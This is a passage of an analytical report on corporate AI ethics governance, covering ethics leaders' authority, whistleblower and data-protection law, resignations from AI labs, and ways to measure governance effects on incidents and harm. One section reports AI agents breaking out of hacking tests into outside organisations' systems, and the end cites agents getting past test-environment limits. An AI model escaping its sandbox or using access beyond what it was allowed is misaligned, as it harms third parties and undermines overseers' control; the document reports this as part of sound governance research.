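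In 2022, a senior manager at Microsoft told the company's Ethics and Society team that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly, according to Platformer. One of them was Kevin Scott, who also helps lead Microsoft's Responsible AI Council.

Managers sometimes decide against a release. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model in the week Robinson's essay appeared, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. A dangerous product can bring lawsuits and drive away customers, so even a manager who cares only about profit may have good reason to stop it. This is consistent with the sceptic's premise, which is only that managers *usually* gain from release. Managers have much less reason to wait when the harm falls on people outside the company, such as rejected job applicants.

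The journalist Jasper Jackson argued in the newsletter Transformer that scrapping the model looked like a good decision but that OpenAI shouldn't have been the one to make it. His objection applies to any voluntary halt, because managers could choose to go ahead with the launch instead.

### What outsiders learn

Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside experts. In 2019 the company accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on body cameras. In May 2022, the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Axon hadn't put this larger plan through the board's usual review.

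Nine of the board's twelve members resigned and published their reasons. Axon paused the project. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said the announcement was meant to start a conversation, and regretted that the members had left before the company could answer their questions.

The board's vote had not stopped Axon, but the public resignations did, at least for a time. The members could speak openly because they didn't depend on Axon for a living and the company had already announced the drones. However, they could not use this pressure again once they had resigned. Axon later set up a new advisory council, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing its body cameras with face recognition. Axon had followed the board's 2019 advice for about six years but was not obliged to continue.

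Employees usually find it harder to speak out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported this, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, which is one reason the public knows his views.

Outsiders find it even harder to learn about AI that a company uses only internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies that develop the most advanced systems will first use them internally and may never release them to the public. An ethics leader could object to such a system and be overruled without any outsider knowing the system existed.

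Stix and colleagues propose that each of these companies create a team and a board to supervise internal use. They also want each company to tell government agencies what its systems can do and how it has tested them. A company could later close its team and board, so informing the government is probably the more important proposal.

The published cases are a poor sample of all disputes because they leave out leaders who lost and stayed silent, and leaders who quietly persuaded a manager to drop a bad idea. They show that companies can overrule or remove their critics, but not how often this happens.

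### A study of "ethics suppression"

A delay hurts a company more if a rival is about to launch a similar product, so competition should weaken an ethics leader's position. Frimpong (2026) examined this at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*. "Ethics suppression" is Frimpong's term for formal ethical oversight that has little effect on decisions. Unlike ethics washing, it doesn't require a wish to impress outsiders. A review can lose its influence because the schedule leaves too little time for it, or because nobody knows which department can act on an objection.

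Frimpong chose companies that met four criteria. They had to develop advanced AI, have a public framework for ethics or responsible AI, face strong competition, and have a documented history of controversy or internal dissent. Frimpong then read public material, including company policies, executives' statements, news reports and academic papers, and sorted the evidence under five headings:

- which ethics structures the company had
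- whether they could influence development or release
- how much competitive pressure the company faced
- whether staff could raise a concern and get a decision delayed
- whether ethical influence survived or weakened

Frimpong reports that the ethics structures at all four companies had much less authority over important decisions than their visibility suggested.

The method can't show that competition caused this, because all four companies faced strong competition and the study had no company under less pressure to compare them with. Frimpong also used controversy as a criterion for choosing cases, so it isn't surprising that they involved conflict. The four cases don't show how common ethics suppression is among AI developers.

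Frimpong acknowledges other limits in the evidence. One researcher did all the coding, without interviews or internal records. Public documents are also more likely to record a researcher's angry departure than a meeting where managers accepted the researcher's advice.

Microsoft is the least convincing case. Frimpong found less visible evidence of conflict there but still presents the company as an example of mature governance under strain, which does not show that the governance gave way. Microsoft's own report describes reviewers who made a radiology product safer before release, so the company could also be evidence that well-organised review can withstand some competitive pressure.

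The study is useful mainly for its definition and its list of things to look for. A researcher with access to a company's records could test the idea properly by comparing how many products reviewers delayed or changed in the months before and after a rival's launch. If the number fell after the launch while the products stayed equally risky, competition would be a likely cause.

### Vetoes and a line to the board

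An ethics leader without a veto must persuade managers to stop a product, whereas managers facing a veto must persuade the leader or find somebody with the power to overrule the decision. Even a written veto is weak if the chief executive can replace the person who uses it. In Frimpong and Botchey's survey, only a fifth of the organisations that described their highest AI governance role said that it could approve or veto systems.

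A reporting line to the board makes it harder to remove an AI ethics leader quietly, because directors can ask why the leader is leaving and can overrule the chief executive. This arrangement is uncommon. Only about 20% of the roles in the same survey reported to the chief executive or the board, and the figure doesn't separate the two. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which in 2024 gained the authority to delay model releases. The three fired researchers addressed their letter to the committee, among others.

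Directors' oversight is also limited because they meet only occasionally and learn most of what they know from the managers they supervise. Many own shares in the company or owe their seats to its chief executive. Tech Brew reports that allies of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have filled the board that once had the power to fire him. A reporting line to the board is therefore most useful if the ethics leader can meet independent directors without the chief executive present.

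### The data protection officer as a model

EU law already protects one kind of internal critic, the data protection officer. Under the GDPR, public bodies must appoint one, and so must companies whose core business involves monitoring people or processing sensitive data on a large scale. The employer must give the officer enough resources and may not tell them how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

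Data protection officers can have other duties as long as these don't create a conflict of interest. In 2022, Berlin's data protection authority announced a €525,000 fine against a company whose officer also managed two firms that processed data for it, which meant he was supposed to check his own decisions.

The GDPR bars employers from dismissing a data protection officer for doing the job, but they can still dismiss one for an unrelated reason. German law required a serious cause for any dismissal. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice allowed that stricter rule, in a case about a company that had dismissed its officer during a reorganisation. Giving AI ethics leaders the German protection would make it much harder for a company to remove one by closing a team.

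Data protection officers cannot veto a company's decisions. They advise the company, check whether it complies with data protection law and act as the regulator's point of contact. Their advice has weight because the regulator can fine the company or order it to stop processing data. Giving AI ethics leaders the same job security, but no regulator to turn to, would protect them better than they are protected today but add little to their power.

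The EU AI Act doesn't require companies to appoint an equivalent officer. It will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but those people supervise a system in use and don't decide whether a developer should release it.

Some AI ethics leaders have partial legal protection because they are also data protection officers. The law protects them if they object to how a CV-screening tool uses applicants' personal data, but probably not if they object to its electricity use. Combining the jobs can also create a conflict of interest, because an officer who helps decide which data the tool uses can't independently check that decision.

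### Whistleblower law

The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act. These rules protect people who report a breach to their employer or a public authority, and in some circumstances people who go to the press. If an employer punishes somebody who made a report, it must prove that it had another reason. The rules do not protect an employee who objects to a product that is lawful but unfair.

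California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models. It therefore covers many people in posts like Robinson's. Protected employees can report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, the federal authorities or certain colleagues. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and regularly inform their directors of the reports.

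The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An AI ethics officer who discovered that a CV tool ranked women too low couldn't use this law. Independent research groups are also missing from the law's list of recipients to whom employees can make protected reports. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's case against the three researchers concerned information they had allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. This law would probably not protect an employee who did that.

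Whistleblower law works best against the sceptic's third premise, because it gives outsiders a way to learn about an override. It is less useful for preventing one, because the employee usually reports after losing the argument. Even an employee who wins a retaliation case may find it hard to work at the company again.

### Outside members

Outside members of an ethics board can criticise a company without risking their careers, but the company still decides whether the board exists. In March 2019, Google announced an AI ethics advisory council of eight outside experts, which was to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google closed the council little more than a week after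 announcing it, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

Google closed the council before it had ever met, so the reason wasn't that the council had opposed a product. The case shows that a company that picks outside members by itself may choose people whom its employees or the public won't accept, and that a council without a fixed term can be closed at the first controversy.

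Meta's Oversight Board, which is made up of outsiders, can order the company to restore or remove individual posts. A separate trust pays for the board's work so that Meta can't simply cut its budget. But the board's wider policy recommendations aren't binding, and it doesn't approve AI products before release.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company and can choose some of the directors who supervise its chief executive, but they don't review individual models.

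These remedies are more effective in combination. A company could let its AI ethics leader pause a release for, say, 30 days, after which only the board could overrule the decision. It could also require the board's consent to dismiss the leader, and publish each year how many times the board had overruled a pause. Managers could still win a dispute, but they would need the board's support, and the published figures would include the decision. A mistaken leader would be difficult to replace and could delay a good product, such as one that finds tumours earlier, though the time limit would reduce that danger.

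### The case for staying inside

People inside a company can act on problems that outsiders never hear about. An ethics leader who gets a hiring tool tested before its release may help thousands of applicants, even without the power to stop the next product. If that leader resigned, the company might appoint somebody less willing to argue or leave the post empty.

People who resign lose this influence but send a public signal. An article on the legal website Lawfare argues that the departures of Leike, Kokotajlo and their colleague Cullen O'Keefe from OpenAI should alarm people. According to the article, if they really believed that AI was deadly dangerous, they would not have left one of the best places to do something about it unless the company had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work.

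"Only" is too strong, because people also leave jobs out of exhaustion or after falling out with a manager. The article itself includes less alarming possible explanations, such as that OpenAI no longer needed the Superalignment team. Still, a resignation is better evidence if the person loses something by it, as Kokotajlo might have by refusing to sign.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked researchers to leave the companies developing the most advanced AI because he didn't think their influence there was worth keeping. He argued that their safety work doesn't slow a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to release. He also doubted that governments would regulate the companies in time.

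Bengio conceded that there are "real reasons to continue", especially access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. The main reply to him is that if the most cautious people leave, the companies will probably continue without them, and their colleagues will hear fewer objections. One researcher is also easy to replace, so leaving would have more effect if many people did it together, particularly people whose skills the companies need to build their next models.

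Bengio's best answer is about why people stay. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Someone who stays for that reason may never find a risk large enough to leave over, whereas someone who stays because they expect to change decisions can check every few months whether they have changed any.

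Bengio has an interest in the outcome, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit developing safer AI, and tells readers it needs people like them. But LawZero is also part of his argument, because it gives researchers another place to do the work.

Another option is to work for an independent evaluator. Benton (2026) left Anthropic for one, METR, arguing in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety. METR's staff can publicly disagree with a developer without risking a job there. They also have unusually good access to Anthropic's systems, so people who leave a company can sometimes still see what happens inside it. However, that access depends on Anthropic's consent, and the company has already stopped METR from publishing some of its evidence.

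The case for leaving is weaker at a bank or a supermarket chain. Bengio's argument depends on the possibility of an irreversible catastrophe, whereas a persistent employee can often reduce the harm from a biased hiring tool. An ethics leader at such a company should probably stay as long as managers sometimes follow the leader's advice, but consider leaving if the company uses the leader's name to reassure customers about products the leader opposed.

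### Restraint chosen by management

Some top executives at these companies also want more caution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down, and Altman has backed the plan, according to Constantin.

If a chief executive followed such a plan and postponed training a new model to improve its security, that would count against a crude version of the sceptic's argument, in which managers always choose speed because a delay costs money and may help rivals. But it wouldn't show that anyone else in the company could have forced the delay, and the same chief executive could shorten or skip the next one.

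A harder test of an ethics leader's authority would be a case where the leader ordered a delay that the chief executive opposed. The company would pass if it followed the order and the leader still had the job a year later.

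## Measured effects on products, incidents and harm

Internal AI governance has an effect if a company's products, or their consequences for people, would have been different without it. The table lists five kinds of effect, each with an example from the firm that makes the CV-screening tool.

| Effect | Example at the CV-tool maker | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Products changed or refused | Reviewers delay a release until the tool passes its bias test | Individual cases, without a comparison group |
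| Test results | The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrows | Improvements after outsiders published poor results |
| Incidents | Fewer employers discover that the tool has wrongly rejected people | Thousands of incidents, but not whether the companies had ethics leaders |
| Faults repaired | Engineers correct a fault that an auditor found | Withdrawals and repairs after public incidents, and auditors' own accounts |
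| Harm to users and others | Fewer qualified applicants miss an interview | No company-level comparison |

Harm is the most important effect and the hardest to measure. For example, a company can count the releases its reviewers delay, but nobody records how many qualified applicants are wrongly denied an interview.

Five searches of preprints and the wider web in late 2026 found no company-level study from 2025 or 2026 linking ethics roles or ethics boards to AI incidents. So few searches could have missed a study, but it is plausible that none exists. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, noted that research lacked figures even on whether companies that monitor their own AI comply better with the rules.

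### What incident records contain

In *Whose Risks Count?*, the largest recent study of companies and AI incidents, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 9,001 incidents from public databases with the reports that companies file with the US securities regulator. For 1,901 incidents, they could check the company's filings from both before and after the event to see whether it had warned investors about that type of risk.

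In half of the cases, the company's filings had never warned of the type of risk involved. Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as crashes involving driver-assistance software, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Alphabet had warned of the kind of risk involved when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the kind involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%.

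Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%), so a count based on company filings would miss nearly all of them.

Public databases are more complete but have a different bias. Two of the main ones draw mostly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), so a famous company may have more recorded incidents than an obscure one with worse products. Definitions of an incident also vary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes a common reporting template as a starting point, which would make companies easier to compare.

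The databases contain some evidence of corrective action. Mumtaz and colleagues examined 480 incidents and found signs of a recall, suspension or withdrawal in 57.5% of them, mostly after harm had occurred and outsiders had applied pressure. Allmendinger and colleagues give two examples: the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. If either company had an ethics leader at the time, an observer could easily have credited that person with a change that regulators or a court had prompted.

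Mumtaz and colleagues also judged that companies had at least partly complied with the EU AI Act's monitoring requirement in 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring, and in 5.3% of those that outsiders found. This gap is weaker evidence for internal monitoring than it looks, because the comparison is partly circular. The researchers used the way an incident came to light as one of their signs of compliance, so incidents that companies detected themselves were likely to score well.

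Only 24 of the 480 incidents were classed as internally detected, and Mumtaz and colleagues warn that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. They scored compliance automatically from incident reports and database entries, including for incidents as early as 2020, long before the Act's requirement applied. Their figures measure signs of monitoring in public reports, not how many people an AI system harmed.

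Some company-level figures are less relevant than they look. *When AI Disclosure Intensifies* (2026) covers 53 large US companies from 2020 to 2024. As companies mentioned AI more often in their annual reports, they at first disclosed more governance problems, such as weak financial controls, and then fewer as mentions rose further. The author cautions that these disclosure patterns do not measure the quality of AI governance.

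BetterCloud's *AI governance is a business risk problem*, a software vendor's blog post, cites an IBM figure that organisations with controls built into their AI systems have 25% fewer incidents than those relying on manual governance. The figure compares technical controls with manual ones, so it doesn't show what an ethics leader adds. The organisations with built-in controls also used 16 times as many AI agents, so it matters whether the 25% is per organisation or per agent.

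### A code, a survey and a scorecard

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) report a randomised experiment on whether a written code changes software developers' decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, who imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the code of ethics of the ACM, an association of computing professionals, and saw a short version of the code. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

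Everyone then considered 11 cases, such as whether to write software that behaves differently when a regulator tests it. They chose between two actions or said they were unsure. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of the cases, whether the participants were students or professionals.

This result counts against the idea that showing employees a set of principles is enough, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect. In a case about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code of ethics chose one particular option, compared with 59% of those who did not see it. A difference of that size can easily arise by chance in groups of about 50. In other cases, the answer was too obvious for a code of ethics to matter. When students had to choose between taking company source code home on a personal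 drive and staying late at work, 27 of the 29 who saw the code of ethics and 32 of the 34 who did not chose to stay late.

The cases were also hypothetical, and participants faced no pressure from managers or launch dates. A real company's code might work worse under those pressures, or better if employees knew that somebody would enforce it.

A real scandal may influence developers more than a code of ethics does. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen emissions scandal said they would write the test-evading software, a statistically significant difference from the other students. However, the researchers did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, so those students may have differed in other ways.

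*Responsible AI practices help companies create value* (Grabmeier, 2024) describes a survey that Dennis Hirsch and colleagues at Ohio State University sent to data governance officials at US companies in early 2023. Nearly 40% of respondents said their company got "a lot" or "a great deal" of value from managing AI responsibly, and none said it got no value. They thought the practices helped most with product quality, ahead of reducing legal risk.

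Hirsch's survey did not measure whether the programmes improved products. It recorded the opinions of respondents, many of whom worked on the programmes, and did not ask how the programmes had improved quality. Most respondents said their programmes were still at an early stage, so many may have been describing benefits they expected. IBM's figures on the returns from chief AI officers, and the survey of product managers about their own conduct, also rely on reports from people with a stake in the results.

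Only 75 people completed Hirsch's survey, most of them at large companies. Hirsch called the response rate relatively low and took it as a sign that few companies had meaningful programmes. If so, the respondents probably came from the companies most interested in the subject, and officials with disappointing programmes may not have replied.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public evidence, rather than companies' opinions, to score 16 companies on eight commitments made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed about a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%.

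One question was whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned it. OpenAI had the highest total even though it had not published enough evidence to earn this point, so a high total may be weak evidence that safety staff have authority inside a company.

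The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to copy the model. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual scores they describe fit the lower figure. Most companies scored very high on marking AI-generated images and sound, but some got full marks because they made no products that generate either.

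A company could also have done everything on the list before it signed. Wang and colleagues had no earlier scores for comparison, and they recommend that companies explain what they changed because of a commitment. Without that information, the scores show which companies publish evidence of good practice but not whether the commitments caused it.

### Share prices after an incident

Financial researchers can measure how far a company's share price falls after bad news, an outcome the company doesn't control. A project described in 2026 scores companies on what they write about CDR and tests whether those with higher scores lose less value after data breaches and AI controversies. The project's published summary includes no results. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Jiang and others found in 2026 that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that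 kind of risk.

Investors may react less because the share price already reflected the risk, or because a company that warned them seems better prepared. Neither explanation means that fewer people were harmed. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 500 applicants, they lose the same opportunities whether the maker's shares fall by 1% or 5%.

A smaller fall in share price could even weaken the incentive to prevent harm. If companies learned that a well-written statement on digital responsibility protects their share price, they could publish one for far less than a safer product costs. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure what the companies did as well as what they wrote.

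### How better detection can look like more harm

Counting incidents seems more direct than studying share prices, but an ethics leader can change the number of failures a company notices as well as the number that occur. If a company reports everything it detects:

reported failures = harmful failures × share detected

Suppose a firm without an ethics leader has 10 harmful AI failures a year and detects 30% of them, and that with a leader it would have 8 and detect 60%.

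| | Without a leader | With a leader | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful failures | 10 | 8 | −20% |
| Share detected | 30% | 60% | doubled |
| Failures reported, on average | 3 | 4.8 | +60% |

The leader has reduced harm by a fifth, but anyone who sees only the reports would conclude that the firm has become much more dangerous. With 8 failures, reports would exceed 3 if the firm detected more than 37.5% of them.

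The error can also make a careless company look better. If the firm later dismissed its ethics staff, had 12 failures and detected only 20% of them, it would report 2.4 on average. Reports would have halved while harm rose by 50%. A manager who had to cut incident reports would find it easier to look for fewer problems than to prevent them.

In *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, Haislip, Lim and Pinsker studied data breaches at large US companies between 2005 and 2013. Companies with a technology committee on the board, or a chief executive with IT expertise, were more likely to detect and report a breach. Companies whose chief financial officer had IT expertise were less likely to report one, which Haislip and colleagues took as a sign of better prevention. Better detection and better prevention are both reasonable explanations, but reports alone cannot confirm either. Companies may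 also report more breaches because their security is worse, or fewer because they look less.

Researchers could separate the two by estimating the share of failures that a company detects. Suppose outside testers examine a group of similar companies and find 20 harmful failures, 12 of which the companies had already found. The companies' detection rate is then about 60%. If they reported 48 failures in total, the true number was probably about 80, because 48 is 60% of 80.

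This estimate works only if outsiders are as likely to find the failures a company missed as the ones it caught. Both groups tend to find the obvious failures, so the estimate overstates the share the company catches and understates the total. The outsiders should therefore use different methods from the company's staff, such as interviewing rejected applicants if the company relies on statistical tests.

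Comparisons of harm should also account for how widely a tool is used and how serious its failures are. A supermarket chain that screens ten times as many job applicants as last year may harm more of them even if its tool has become fairer, so the comparison should use wrongful rejections per 1,000 qualified applicants. A rejected application should also count as less serious than a missed cancer.

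### Selection and new rules

Even perfect counts of incidents and harm would not show that an ethics leader caused a difference, because companies choose whether to appoint one. A careful company may appoint a leader and also test its products well, so the leader could get credit for testing the company already did. This bias could be large where few companies have acted. In ISS Governance's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), only 245 of 3,048 US companies (8%) disclosed board oversight of AI. Those companies probably differ from the other 92% in several ways.

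Selection can also make governance look harmful. A company may appoint an ethics leader because it has just had a scandal or is about to release a risky product. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies responses to AI incidents and includes changes to board structure and oversight as one category. If incidents lead to new boards, companies with boards will have had more incidents than companies without them, even if the boards work well.

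Timing can also make an AI ethics leader look more effective than they are. A company that appoints a leader after an unusually bad year will probably have fewer failures the next year anyway, just as a student who gets their worst mark usually does better in the next exam. Someone who compared only those two years would credit the leader with a return to normal.

Allmendinger and colleagues found that the share of incidents involving a type of risk the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. During that period, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to very large platforms, the US issued an executive order on AI, and the EU AI Act entered into force. The effects of these events can't be separated using their data, though the rise in disclosure across many types of risk after ChatGPT's release suggests a common cause rather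 than a single law. Many companies also created AI governance posts in this period, so anyone comparing only 2022 with 2026 could attribute the fall to those posts even if they didn't cause it.

Regulation can also change what a company writes down. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) warns that investors could use companies' internal reports to argue that reassuring public statements about AI were false. A company worried about such a lawsuit might disclose more risks publicly or word its internal reports more carefully. Either response would change the records that researchers study, regardless of who led the company's ethics work.

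### AI agents that broke out of tests

In 2026, AI agents from several leading developers broke into outside organisations' systems. In one case, mentioned by Corporate Compliance Insights (2026), OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These developers employ many safety specialists and publish detailed safety rules, but the incidents alone do not show that such staff make no difference.

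The incidents show that a large safety staff is not enough to prevent serious failures, so the size of a company's safety team does not prove that its agents are under control. They also show that failures in a company's safety work can affect people who never agreed to take part in it.

Incident counts do not show how many incidents would have happened without the ethics staff. The developers with the most such staff also build the most capable agents, which can find security flaws and use them to break into systems. A simple chatbot can't do this, so comparing these developers' incident counts with those of a small firm that uses one would not show whether the staff reduce incidents.

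Some of the incidents happened during tests of the agents' hacking abilities. A developer that never ran such tests would have avoided those break-ins but would have learned less about what its agents could do after release. Safety staff may also have helped discover and disclose the incidents. A developer that reports four break-ins is not necessarily less safe than one that reports none, because the second developer may not have checked for break-ins.

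Companies' internal records of warnings, delays and refusals before the incidents would be more useful than the number of incidents, because they would help to show how staff and managers had handled the risks. If specialists had warned that a test environment was insecure and managers had gone ahead, the specialists lacked authority, and hiring more of them without giving them more power might not help. If nobody had noticed the danger, the company would need better expertise or more time for checks. If staff had stopped several similar tests and missed one, they may have prevented a great deal of harm despite the public failure.

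These incidents also provide little evidence about an ethics leader at a supermarket chain, who deals with a hiring tool the company bought and can switch it off while someone checks the results.

### A comparison with workplace diversity

Researchers studying workplace diversity have answered a similar question much better. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combined a survey of 708 private US workplaces with the staffing reports that employers must send to the federal government. The data covered 1971 to 2002. The study compared the make-up of management before and after each workplace introduced a diversity measure, while allowing for national trends and many changes within the workplace.

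Making a person or group responsible for diversity was associated with larger gains in diversity among managers than training was. The figures below are changes in the odds that a manager belonged to each demographic group.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | No significant change | −7% | No significant change |

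Some gains were small in absolute terms. At an average workplace that set up a committee, the estimated share of managers who were black women rose from 1.4% to 1.8%. Kalev and colleagues also found that some other programmes worked better where somebody was responsible for diversity. At those workplaces, for example, training was associated with gains for white women.

Their explanation is decoupling, which happens when managers put aside a goal that is everyone's responsibility but nobody's main job so they can meet production and financial targets. In the interviews, AI ethics workers describe much the same problem with product launches, so it is reasonable to expect a named AI ethics leader to achieve more than an ethics course.

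But the result may not carry over to AI, partly because an AI ethics leader can change how many failures a company finds, whereas a diversity manager does not change how the government counts women in management. An employer also knows how many women it has promoted, but the maker of a CV tool has to design a test to learn whether the tool treats women fairly.

The law often supported the people responsible for diversity. Federal contractors had to write plans with goals and timetables, and give the person in charge authority, resources and access to top management. Most AI ethics leaders have no such guarantee. They may also have to oppose something the company expects to profit from, whereas promoting more women seldom means cancelling a product.

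Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between employers, such as a tradition of fairness, but cannot fully remove the effect of other changes that happened at the same time as the appointment. For example, a new chief executive who cared about diversity might both hire a diversity manager and promote more women. The manager's estimated effect would then include some of the chief executive's.

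### Studies that could measure the effect

Researchers could use a similar before-and-after method on AI ethics leaders, because companies appoint them in different years. Companies that have not yet made an appointment can show what would have happened anyway:

estimated effect = change at companies with a new leader − change at companies still without one

Suppose that hiring tools at both groups of companies shortlist equally qualified women 6 percentage points less often than men. Two years later, the gap has fallen to 3 points at the companies that appointed a leader and to 5 points at the others. The gap fell by 1 point even without a leader, perhaps because of a new law or better software, so the estimated effect of the appointments is the other 2 points.

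The same outside team should measure the gap at every company, for example by submitting pairs of invented CVs that differ only in whether the applicant appears to be a man or a woman. The count would then not depend on how hard an ethics leader searched for faults. The researchers should also check that the two groups followed similar trends before the appointments, and look separately at companies that appointed someone after a scandal. Accidental differences in timing, such as a candidate starting a year late because of illness, would be especially useful.

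Researchers who measure the effects of AI ethics leaders should record each leader's powers. Averaging results for leaders who can veto a release with results for those who can only advise could hide a large effect of the veto.

A company could get stronger evidence about its reviews by randomly choosing which medium-risk projects get a thorough examination by its ethics specialists in addition to the normal checks. Every project should still get the normal checks, because it would be wrong to leave a dangerous medical product unreviewed for the sake of an experiment. With enough projects, the two groups would be alike on average in everything but the extra review, so they would have similarly skilled engineers and face similar laws.

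Outside testers would examine all the products before release and again six months later, without knowing which ones had received the extra review. They would count serious faults, and the company would record which products it had changed, delayed or dropped. The company should also follow up on the findings, since many auditors report that companies ignore some of their advice. A review that found many faults but led to no repairs would then count as a failure.

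Engineers move between teams and may copy a good idea from a reviewed project, which would make the extra review look less effective than it was. Assigning whole departments instead of single projects would reduce this problem, but the company would need more projects to get a clear answer.

Even without that complication, a study would need many products. If 10% of products normally had a serious fault and the extra review cut this to 5%, a study would need about 430 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. If the review cut the share only to 8%, the study would need about 3,200 in each group. Even Microsoft, which has nearly 2,500 generative AI submissions a year, would need more than two years of cases to detect the smaller effect. Several companies could reach the total sooner by running the same trial together.

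Researchers and companies should publish the plan before the trial starts, including which faults count as serious. Otherwise a company could measure several outcomes and publish only the one that improved. The researchers would also need the right to publish results that embarrass the company.

Neither design would work directly for rare catastrophes, because even thousands of projects might not include one. Researchers would have to count a more common warning sign, such as an agent getting past the limits of its test environment, and monitor both groups equally well.
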